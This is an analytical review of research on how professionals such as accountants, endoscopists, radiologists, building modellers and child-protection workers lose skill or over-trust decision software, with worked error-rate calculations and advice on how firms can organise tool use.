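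### Accountants whose software disappeared

A Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees, which researchers call AccComp, unintentionally tested whether its accountants could work without their software. They accounted for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery that a business keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its life, and Finnish rules let a company do this at one rate in its accounts and another in its tax return. If the accounts write off €2,500 of a machine's cost each year and the tax return €2,000, after three years there is a difference of €1,500 that somebody must have tracked and entered in the right place. AccComp had software that calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

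In 2015, after at least seven years with this software, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the company's IT. The new system could not do the job, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that when managers asked which features the new system should have, the accountants could not give a full list, because they had not known everything the old one did. Managers left out the function that allocated the differences between accounts and tax, apparently because they thought it was a luxury. Months later the balance sheets stopped matching, and the accountants discovered that nobody had allocated any differences for two years.

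*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the years before the change in more detail. The old software was very reliable, and the tax office rarely had cause to complain. Accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them. When officials did ask a question, the software suggested an answer, and one accountant recalled pasting it into the reply. Another often stopped listening in training sessions about new tax rules, since the software would take care of them. The accountants remained legally responsible for the returns throughout.

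The interviews contain an example of each route to deskilling. One accountant had managed fixed assets by hand before the software arrived but had forgotten how. A colleague who started this work at around the time the software arrived had never learned. Neither gap had any visible effect while the software ran, and the accountants were not worried. The problem got worse when the person responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge current left soon after the managers' decision.

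The accountants did recover. They rebuilt the old tax form in a spreadsheet and checked new calculations against past results from the old program. They solved hard cases together and wrote manuals, while the company sent them on courses and bought advice from the old software's supplier. The decision frustrated their manager, who thought the team had become better at noticing when a number made no sense but still wanted automation back, because manual work was using up almost all the profit on the service.

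The case shows how a skill can fade unnoticed in a real workplace, but not how much skill the accountants lost. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom did little or no fixed-asset work. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and people may remember their former competence as greater than it was. The work also became harder, and even an accountant with perfect skills would have found spreadsheets slow. Part of the trouble came from managers who bought a system without a necessary function, though accountants who understood the process would have had a better chance of stopping the purchase.

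Other case studies have had different results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite Sayed's 2006 study of a company-wide planning system, which found that the system did not deskill employees. They suggest that results conflict partly because deskilling stays hidden while the tool keeps working. This is plausible, but if it is true, studying people who still have their tool cannot disprove that the tool deskills them. Testing that requires taking the tool away. AccComp could have done this with little effort by having an accountant work out one client's assets by hand once a year and compare the result with the software's.

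### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence on professionals at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths. AI detection software analyses the video and marks suspicious spots.

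Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

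*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal. The study took place in real clinics and measured something that matters to patients. But doctors were not randomly assigned to the two periods, each period was short, and all the centres were in one country. The season, a general trend or a change in the kinds of patients could therefore explain some of the drop. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that, once AI was introduced, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not. This stopped doctors from reserving the software for difficult patients, but the patients of early 2022 could still have differed from those of autumn 2021.

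A change in patients can easily move a detection rate by a few points. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If a tenth of all patients moved from the first group to the second, the overall rate would fall by almost 3 points with no change in anyone's skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and exposure to AI was still associated with about 31% lower odds of detection, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Similar clinics that had not yet bought the software would have made a useful comparison group.

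Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and included a third phase. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers used the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres as a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

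Among the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, which is no clear change. Among the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Most of the apparent gain between the first and last phases disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations, because the three inexperienced doctors who had found polyps most often from the start did 41% of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but it did not. The inexperienced doctors did better while using AI and seem to have learned little from it, but they were not measurably worse afterwards than before.

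The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before has a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Their detection rate was 28.3% before, so the rate afterwards could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. That range allows a fall of 5 points, and the Polish interval includes falls as small as 1.6 points. A small loss of skill would fit both studies, and so would a larger loss in Poland than in Norway. The results might also really differ, because AI did not raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate and they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so a doctor who began to miss only the smallest ones would get the same score.

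The findings for the less experienced doctors need even more care. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout. Trainees normally hope to improve over many months of practice, so "no change" could mean that AI did no harm, or that it held back some progress. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear effect of time on detection, which makes the second possibility somewhat less likely.

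These studies also show that an unaided test needs a lot of data when the outcome is a yes or no. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires about 1,370 examinations in each phase. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did 678 before AI and 476 after it. Judging a single doctor is even harder, because someone whose true rate is 30% can easily score anywhere from 21% to 39% over 100 examinations. One experienced doctor in the study went from 36% to 34% to 28% over the three phases, and another from 14% to 22% to 28%. Either change might be due to chance, so a clinic could be mistaken to act on it.

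Other research on AI and the training of these doctors is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with and without AI, and report better quality from those trained with it. They looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the difference. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result "a reassuring signal". For now, a hospital has reason to keep measuring its doctors' unaided detection rates, but the evidence is too weak to justify switching the software off.

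### Building modellers without their models

In building design, the University of Bath survey mentioned in earlier sections tested modellers without simulation software. Imam, Coley and Walker (2017), in *The building performance gap*, gave 108 modellers a description of a real building and asked how much 21 inputs, from wall insulation to hours of occupation, mattered to its annual energy demand. The researchers used detailed measurements of the building's energy use, temperatures and occupancy to make a model of it. They then changed one input at a time, recorded how much the annual energy figure changed, and ranked the inputs by their effect.

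The modellers' rankings bore little relation to this list. The modellers also disagreed with one another, and many thought an input was important when others thought it irrelevant. The researchers sorted the modellers into groups with similar answers and concluded that a quarter of them appeared to do worse than someone answering at random. Modellers with higher qualifications or many years of experience were no more accurate. Imam and colleagues concluded that these modellers, and by implication the profession, could not count as "modelling literate".

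Scoring "worse than random" may be less damning than it sounds. Suppose a modeller's score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. Half of all people who ranked 21 inputs at random would score below zero. Modellers with a little understanding, enough to average 0.15, would still score below zero about a quarter of the time through bad luck. The weak match across the whole sample is better evidence of a problem than the scores of the bottom quarter. Coley and Imam (2016) published the survey answers and their analysis as a spreadsheet, so critics can check the details.

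The press drew much stronger conclusions from the findings. CIBSE Journal's *Energy modellers reject blame for performance gap* (2017) reports that *The Telegraph* accused modellers of misleading building owners and compared the affair to the diesel emissions scandal. Coley told the newspaper that building modelling was not "fit for purpose". But the survey did not link modellers' answers to the energy bills of buildings they had worked on, so it could not show how much of the gap between predicted and actual energy use comes from modellers' poor judgement.

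In their reply, Diamond and Das Bhaumik argue that the test was unfair. Modellers use software because the parts of a building affect one another in ways that are hard to work out mentally. The effect of wall insulation, for instance, depends on how much heat people and equipment give off indoors and on how well the ventilation works. Anyone would therefore struggle to predict small differences between inputs without software. Diamond and Das Bhaumik think the results support them, because experienced and highly qualified modellers did no better than the rest.

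Experience may not have helped because the task was close to impossible, in which case the survey shows very little about skill. Or the task was possible, and years of modelling had not taught people which inputs matter. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. A few easier questions would have helped, because modellers who got only those right would have shown where their understanding stopped. A second building would also have helped, since the right order of inputs depends on the building. Someone who mostly models offices may have sound instincts that do not suit the building in the survey.

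Diamond and Das Bhaumik also largely concede that modellers should have better instincts. They say that a feel for how a model will turn out helps people build it efficiently and catch errors. They want modellers to question input values that look unrealistic. This weakens their objection, because a modeller who doesn't know which inputs matter won't know which values to question first. Software can rank the inputs, but somebody has to think of running the ranking, and a bad entry in the model may make the ranking wrong.

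The survey gives no evidence that compliance tools caused the poor answers, because it did not compare people who use the tools with people who do not, or test anyone before and after years of compliance work. The poor answers could equally come from weak teaching of building physics or from the lack of feedback from finished buildings. Imam and colleagues call for better physics education. Researchers could test whether compliance work plays a part by giving the same questions, plus some easier ones, to modellers who mostly produce compliance calculations and to modellers who mostly forecast energy use and later see the meter readings. They would need to match the two groups for training and experience to avoid the same difficulty as in the studies of audit firms.

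## Deciding how much novices and experts should rely on the score

A firm that has tested its designers without the checker knows which of them can judge a building alone, but it still has to decide how much weight each should give the score when the checker is available. Arnold and Sutton argued in 1998 that a tool far more expert than its user increases the risk of bad decisions, and that the best results come when user and tool are about equally expert. This suggests that relying on the score may be riskier for beginners, even though they might seem to need it most.

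### The theory of technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton developed the theory of technology dominance, the source of the two routes to deskilling described earlier, to explain why most large professional firms gave up on expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge in software. The firms had promoted these systems in the 1980s as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but most abandoned them about a decade later. The theory has eight propositions. Four concern when professionals rely on a decision aid, two the decisions they then make, and two the long-term effects on their skills and their profession. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, a 2022 working paper that Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023) later published in a journal, keeps these propositions and adds reasons for them.

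Reliance, in this theory, is the degree to which people let a tool's workings and output influence their decisions. Among people with little or moderate experience, it falls as experience grows. Experienced people rely on a tool more when the task is complex, when they know the tool well, and when its method seems close to an expert's. A newly qualified designer may therefore use an energy checker's answer on every job. A designer with fifteen years' practice may ignore it for a plain warehouse but use it for a glass-roofed swimming pool, provided the tool is familiar and its steps make sense.

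Users judge for themselves whether a tool's steps make sense. The 1998 version assumed that experts know the best method and can recognise it in a tool. Sutton and colleagues dropped this assumption because most studies tested people who were experienced but not true experts. A designer may therefore trust a tool because it contains the same mistakes the designer makes.

The evidence on what drives reliance is fairly good but has gaps. Hampton's 2005 experiment tested all four conditions together, but every participant reported high familiarity with the tool, so it could not test whether familiarity matters. Sutton and colleagues also claim strong support from Williams's *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (2020), which analysed one organisation's business records. They put the number of decisions at over 100,000, while Williams counts just over 4,900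 transactions. Williams found that people relied less on more complex aids. If a complex aid is a sign of a complex task, as Sutton and colleagues suggest, this result runs against the theory that task complexity makes experienced people rely on a tool more.

Novices can make mistakes both in entering a tool's inputs and in judging its result. The tool's advice depends on inputs that the novice has to gather and interpret. Suppose a novice copies an American U-factor of 0.06 into a form that expects metric units. The correct metric value is 0.34, so the software checks a wall that loses less than a fifth as much heat as the real one. An experienced designer would see at once that no ordinary wall performs that well. The novice also lacks the knowledge to tell whether the result is reasonable.

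Sutton and colleagues add that novices focus on completing the tool's steps instead of thinking about the decision, notice surface details more than underlying patterns, and come to overrate their knowledge. Much of this rests on research into internet search, where people tend to remember where they found a fact instead of the fact itself, and feel more knowledgeable for having found it quickly. Sutton and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test whether this applies to professional software. The audit studies they cite give mixed evidence of overconfidence. In one, novices thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the software made the work so easy. In another, junior auditors readily admitted that they did not understand the automated tasks they were completing.

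According to the theory, experts benefit from a tool when it works like a colleague. Both contribute to the decision, and the expert can question the tool's advice and keeps some control. Arnold and Sutton based this on evidence that pairs of people decide better than individuals. The benefit lasts only while the expert keeps taking part. If experts can choose when to leave a case to the software, they will probably do so occasionally at first, then more often as they get busier and the software keeps performing well. This saves time in the short term, but Sutton and colleagues expect experts eventually to stop taking part altogether, lose practice and become as vulnerable as novices to the tool's mistakes. A firm's judgement of who is an expert may therefore be out of date five years after it buys the software.

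The theory predicts that novices who rely on an expert tool will make worse decisions than experts who rely on it. That could be true even if the tool greatly improves the novices' work, because they might do even worse without it. To decide who should use a tool, a manager has to compare each group's results with and without it, and the theory leaves out that comparison.

### What happens when the tool is wrong

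Arnold and Sutton, who proposed the theory, helped to run one of the experiments that support it. In *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004) gave a decision aid to people with different levels of expertise in insolvency, the handling of companies that cannot pay their debts. The experts were partners, directors and managers. The aid reduced bias in their judgements and increased it in the novices', as Arnold and Sutton had predicted, although a less biased judgement is not always correct.

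Goddard (2012) had 26 British GPs each work through 20 prescribing cases online for the thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, which was the basis for a 2014 journal article. In each case, the GPs wrote a prescription, saw a simulated system's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was correct in 70% of cases.

The advice helped overall, raising the share of the 520 cases in which the doctors prescribed correctly from 50.4% to 58.3%. They corrected 68 wrong answers but gave up 27 right ones. Those 27 are 5.2% of all cases and 17.3% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong. Even the second figure understates how often bad advice misled doctors who were initially right, because the 156 cases include some in which the doctor was already wrong. If the doctors were initially right in about half of the 156 cases, as they were overall, they abandoned about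 a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted. On the same assumption, they corrected a little over a third of their wrong answers when the system was right, so they were about as willing to follow bad advice as good.

Even the four doctors who called the system unreliable changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two of them replaced correct answers with wrong ones. But the group as a whole followed the advice too little. If they had adopted every recommendation, they would have been right 70% of the time.

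In this experiment, Goddard found that doctors with 2 to 12 years' experience changed more answers than those with 15 to 40 years. Sutton and colleagues cite it as showing that bad advice affected experienced doctors less, but the difference in harmful changes could have been due to chance (p = 0.07, apparently on a one-sided test). Years of experience had no clear relation to accuracy, with or without the advice, which gives managers a reason not to treat length of service as a measure of expertise. With 26 volunteers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

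*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a much clearer difference between novices and experts. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted breast X-rays into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

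| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise made a difference of less than 3 percentage points when the suggestion was correct and about 26 points when it was wrong. A firm that judges its staff by their results while the tool is working well could therefore conclude that it no longer needs experts.

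The table also shows that the inexperienced readers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the system had suggested it, but only about 20% of the time when it had suggested another. Across the 40 cases, accuracy works out to about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced. The system's suggestions were correct in 70% of those cases, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by accepting every one.

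*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study's AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nobody's treatment depended on the readings. The researchers also acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. If the 12 X-rays with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the drop was due to that difficulty rather than to the suggestions.

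A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it among inexperienced readers. It fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each figure covers only 30 readings, but the pattern is the same as in the mammography experiment.

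Those are commission errors, but readers also make omission errors when software flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined X-rays that included cancers the AI had missed. On those cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The unmarked images seem to have reassured them, as a clean compliance report might reassure a plan reviewer.

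The same review describes an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A novice who asks a senior colleague instead of a tool can therefore still be misled, so the choice between them should depend on how often each is wrong and whether anyone would notice.

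### Users who improved, and users who resisted

Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, gave students and law enforcement professionals a decision aid for judging whether people in recorded interviews were lying about something serious. Both groups became more accurate with the aid, but the professionals gained no more than the students, contrary to the prediction that experts benefit more. The students relied on the aid more, as the theory predicts. Both groups often discounted its advice, and many professionals did not open its explanation when it contradicted them.

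One possible reason is that the professionals were not experts at detecting lies. Police officers often never find out whether a person they believed had lied, so they lack the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. If so, the study gave a better-informed tool to two groups of near-novices, and both improved. That result is still difficult to explain with a theory that stresses the danger of such pairings.

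Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2009), in *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment*, tested an aid that asked users for their own observations, a form of participation that is supposed to improve experts' decisions. Being asked made people more willing to accept the aid's advice. Users became more accurate when the aid analysed only the speaker's language, but not when it also asked for their observations.

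Mammography offers further evidence that a good tool helps both novices and experts. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, readers with AI help rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case 77.3% of the time on average, up from 73.9% without it, and the trend was the same for junior and senior readers. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.61 among juniors and from 0.54 to 0.61 among seniors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain in agreement is weaker evidence, since readers who all follow the same tool will agree more whether or not it is right.

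*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, with two readers, or to AI-supported screening. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but this trial gives a better idea of the overall benefit because its results also reflect how often the advice is wrong in practice.

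Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial in the review, 50 doctors worked on complex diagnostic cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little, but one explanation the researchers offered is that they dismissed correct suggestions.

The most reassuring evidence about human supervision comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Staff decided whether to send someone to investigate, but if the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label and they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software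 had been miscalculating some inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. The workers had paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

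They did not always follow the label. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits supported these choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

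These results do not prove that the workers spotted the errors. The workers may have reached their own conclusions from the call and the family's records, given the score some weight, and so ended up nearer to the corrected score. The corrected score is also only a better estimate of a child's situation. Either way, the practical result for a manager is similar, because workers with their own information and the authority to disagree limited the damage from a faulty tool.

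The workers had unusually favourable conditions. They could see the original records, including the history that the software had turned into zeros, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would have done as well, but their study has no such comparison group, so it shows only what experienced workers can do.

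The type of task may also explain some of the differences between studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as in a cockpit or from an X-ray, where a person could in principle work out the answer. They add that studies have mostly found the opposite tendency, ignoring an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, in forecasts of what people will do. Whether a building meets a code is a question with an answer, so over-reliance is probably the greater risk in compliance checking.

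### Child protection workers and their forms

Philip Gillingham, a social worker turned researcher, was particularly concerned with what happens to newcomers. He spent part of 2007 observing child protection staff in Queensland, Australia, whose department had introduced four Structured Decision Making tools in the hope of making decisions better and more consistent. The tools are forms from the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin that guide decisions when a report about a child comes in and during the investigation.

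The workers hardly used the forms to make decisions. Gillingham, in *Social work and child protection*, says simply that they did not use them. They treated a form for rating a family's risk as paperwork, so it did little to direct help to the children who most needed it. Gillingham and Humphreys (2009) concluded that workers were not using the tools as the designers intended and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. In the subtitle of *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), Gillingham asks whether the department was "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

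Technology dominance cannot explain how forms that people barely used could hold back their learning, because the theory applies only when users rely on the tool. A likelier explanation is how the department staffed the work. Most of the workers were not qualified social workers, and managers expected in-house training and decision tools to make up for this. An employer that thinks a form contains the expertise has less reason to hire people who already have it or to teach those who do not. Gillingham similarly concludes that much depends on how an organisation regards its tools in relation to its workers' expertise.

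Even the forms' developers said the tools could only supplement professional judgement, and Gillingham reports that they were horrified to learn how few of the workers were qualified. Some unqualified workers nevertheless did excellent work. They felt ill-equipped for the job and took every chance to learn more, but what they wanted to know would not fit into a few weeks' training or a set of forms.

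Close observation is a good way to discover that people fill in a form without using it to decide, which completed files would never reveal. It is less useful for judging how much expertise the workers failed to develop. Gillingham did not compare them with similar newcomers who had no forms, and their lack of professional education could explain much of what he saw.

The case for structure starts with the problems that arise when each worker decides alone. Keddell and Hyslop interviewed child protection workers at three New Zealand offices for *Networked Decisions* because families in similar situations can receive different decisions. They traced the differences partly to the case and partly to the office, its relations with other offices and outside influences. A family has good reason to object if the outcome depends on which office handles its case, and a common form at least requires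 every office to consider the same facts.

In structured professional judgement, a research-based tool typically sets out which factors to consider, and a trained person weighs them and makes the decision. Breckon and Hay argued for this approach in a joint report by the innovation charity Nesta and the NSPCC, a British children's charity. They call the supposed conflict between evidence and professional judgement "misplaced and outdated". They also want social workers to have better education in using evidence, time to learn from colleagues and their own experience, and a part in producing research.

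They argue for a policy but did not test it, and Meehl's evidence raises a difficulty for it. If formulas often do better than professionals who have the same facts, letting the professional make the final decision may lose some of the benefit. The Allegheny results suggest that this risk is worth taking when workers have information that the tool lacks or has got wrong. Structured professional judgement also requires trained professionals. In Queensland, most workers lacked the education that the form was supposed to support, so what Gillingham saw there is only weak evidence against the method when trained workers use it.

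### A break-even point for novices

A novice can be better off with a tool even when they accept most of its errors. Suppose a novice working alone makes errors in 200 of 1,000 cases, and a tool is wrong in 50 of the same cases. If the novice accepts 40 of the tool's 50 errors and makes no others, they make 40 errors instead of 200.

Then conditions change, perhaps because the firm takes on a new kind of building, or because the building code changes and the software isn't updated. The tool is now wrong in 300 cases out of 1,000. The novice still accepts four in five of its errors, which results in 240 mistakes, and would make fewer by working alone.

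If *u* is the novice's error rate alone, *a* the share of the tool's errors that the novice accepts, and *e* the tool's error rate, the two options are equal when

$$a \times e = u, \quad \text{so} \quad e = \frac{u}{a} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.25.$$

The tool helps this novice as long as it is wrong in fewer than 25% of cases.

The calculation assumes that the novice accepts every correct output and gets the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. It also assumes that the novice still accepts 80% of the tool's errors as the tool gets worse, and that the new conditions do not make the work harder for a novice working alone. Finally, it assumes that every error is equally harmful, which would be false if the tool's mistakes were mostly trivial or mostly dangerous.

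The break-even point depends most on the assumption that the novice accepts every correct output. If the novice wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, the break-even point falls from 25% to 20%, and if they reject 10%, it falls to about 14%. Dratsch's inexperienced readers were wrong in about 20% of cases where the suggestion was correct. A novice with that error rate here would need a perfect tool just to do as well as they did without it.

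Now add an expert who makes 100 errors alone and accepts half of the tool's errors, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Errors in 1,000 cases | Alone | Tool wrong in 50 | Tool wrong in 300 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 200 | 40 | 240 | 25% |
| Expert | 100 | 25 | 150 | 20% |

The expert makes fewer errors than the novice in every column, as the theory of technology dominance would predict. But the good tool helps the novice more, reducing the novice's errors by 160 and the expert's by 75. The expert also stops benefiting at a lower tool error rate, having less to gain from help. Other numbers could reverse this. For example, an expert who accepted only a fifth of the tool's errors would benefit until the tool was wrong half the time.

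None of this helps unless someone notices that the tool has become worse. A firm can have a competent person judge 100 cases a month without seeing the scores, then look into every disagreement. A rise in the tool's errors from about 5 to about 30 would be easy to notice. Counting how often users overrule the tool takes less work. In the example, the novice rejects 10 outputs per 1,000 when the tool is good and 60 when it is bad, so even a trusting user's overrides can signal a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends studying override rates as a safety indicator, but nobody has yet shown how well they work, and they would fail if users had stopped disagreeing with the tool altogether.

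### Who should use the tool, and for which cases

The case for letting novices follow the score is strong when the work is routine and the tool is reliable. Novices make fewer errors, similar cases get similar answers, and experts have time for other work. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as routine, because a novice may not see that a case is unusual. The firm should therefore define routine work in advance, for example by listing the building types on which it has compared the tool's results with independent answers, and send all other cases to an experienced colleague.

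Unusual cases should go to experts, because their knowledge makes the most difference there. They should look at the case before they see the score and have access to the original documents, as the hotline workers in Allegheny did. This takes more time, and some experts will overrule the tool when it is right. A record of the kind Meehl proposed would show whether a particular expert's overrides improve the results.

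A common compromise is for a novice to do the work with the tool and an expert to review it. The firm gets most of the time savings and the novice gets corrections. But if the reviewer sees the tool's result first, the same wrong answer may mislead both people. Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Hiding the result from the reviewer for a sample of files makes the check more independent, but the firm then has to do part of the work twice.

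Experts will also want to leave easy cases to the software, which makes sense if their time is expensive. The danger is the gradual withdrawal that Sutton and colleagues describe, which each skipped case makes a little worse. A firm can set a minimum number of cases that every expert must work through in full, and use the unaided tests described earlier to check whether that number is high enough.

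Novices who are expected to become experts need to work on some cases without the tool. In the example, taking it away for 100 of the 1,000 cases would produce about 20 errors instead of 4, so a reviewer would have about 16 more to catch. A design office that checks drawings before anyone builds from them can accept that. It is much harder to accept where a mistake could hurt someone straight away, but firms doing that kind of work could have novices practise on old cases with known answers instead.

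Warning people about the tool's mistakes is easier than any of these arrangements but unlikely to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all had 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for their clients' tax returns but still stopped checking the software's reports, so legal responsibility alone may not have this effect.

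Job titles and years of service are a poor way for a firm to decide who counts as an expert. In Goddard's study, the more experienced doctors were not measurably more accurate, and an expert who has left the work to software for years may have become worse at it. A recent test on the same kind of case, taken without the software, is a better guide, and the firm should repeat it when the software, the rules or the work changes.

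## Designing the tool so that its users learn

A firm can decide who relies on the score without changing the software. The people who design or order the software also make choices that affect how much users learn from ordinary work. A tool may prescribe every step or let the user choose the order, and it may show its verdict at once or only after the user has answered. Explanations may appear automatically or on request. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on students and junior accountants.

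### Why organisations fix the steps

Large accounting firms increasingly choose restrictive audit systems, for sensible reasons. A system that takes every team through the same steps enforces the firm's method in all its offices. Arnold and colleagues add that firms hope for more efficient audits, an edge over competitors, and uniform files that they can defend to regulators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, has evaluated the procedures built into every major firm's system. A partner justifying an audit can therefore point to steps that the regulator has already examined. Novices also tend to prefer restrictive systems.

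In *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, Dowling and Leech (2014) studied a system that one of the four largest firms had designed in response to stricter regulation. From internal documents and interviews, they concluded that the firm could have used many of the system's features to coerce auditors but had not done so. The auditors liked the system and said it helped them audit effectively. In a 2012 draft, Dowling and Leech also report that audit team members consulted one another more often and sooner.

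In *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) read the same study less favourably. New auditors felt that they knew much more with the system than they would have without it. Sutton and colleagues doubt that these auditors were acquiring the knowledge themselves, and compare the auditors' work to an assembly line. Experienced auditors felt restricted by the system. For example, reviewers had to sign off every minor document before they could turn to the riskiest parts of an audit.

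Both accounts may be right, since people can like a system that teaches them little. The interviews recorded how capable the novices felt, so measuring their actual ability would require testing them without the system. The reviewers' complaint looks easier to fix. A firm could require the same complete file at the end of every audit while letting experienced staff choose the order of work. Managers would have less control during the audit, but the regulator would see the same documents.

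Fixed steps also affect what people notice, which matters because no list can cover every possible problem. In *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, Seow (2011) ran an experiment comparing two versions of a tool, one more restrictive than the other. The task concerned internal controls, the checks that protect a company from error and fraud, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Users of the more restrictive version were worse at finding problems that the software had not prompted them to consider. Because the experiment compared two versions of a tool, it is better evidence about design than the comparisons between audit firms described earlier.

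An energy compliance tool might have fields for walls, windows and the roof but none for a loading door that stands open all day. Before opening the form, the tool could prompt the designer to write down anything unusual about the building. This would take a minute or two, though answering the same question on every job can also become routine.

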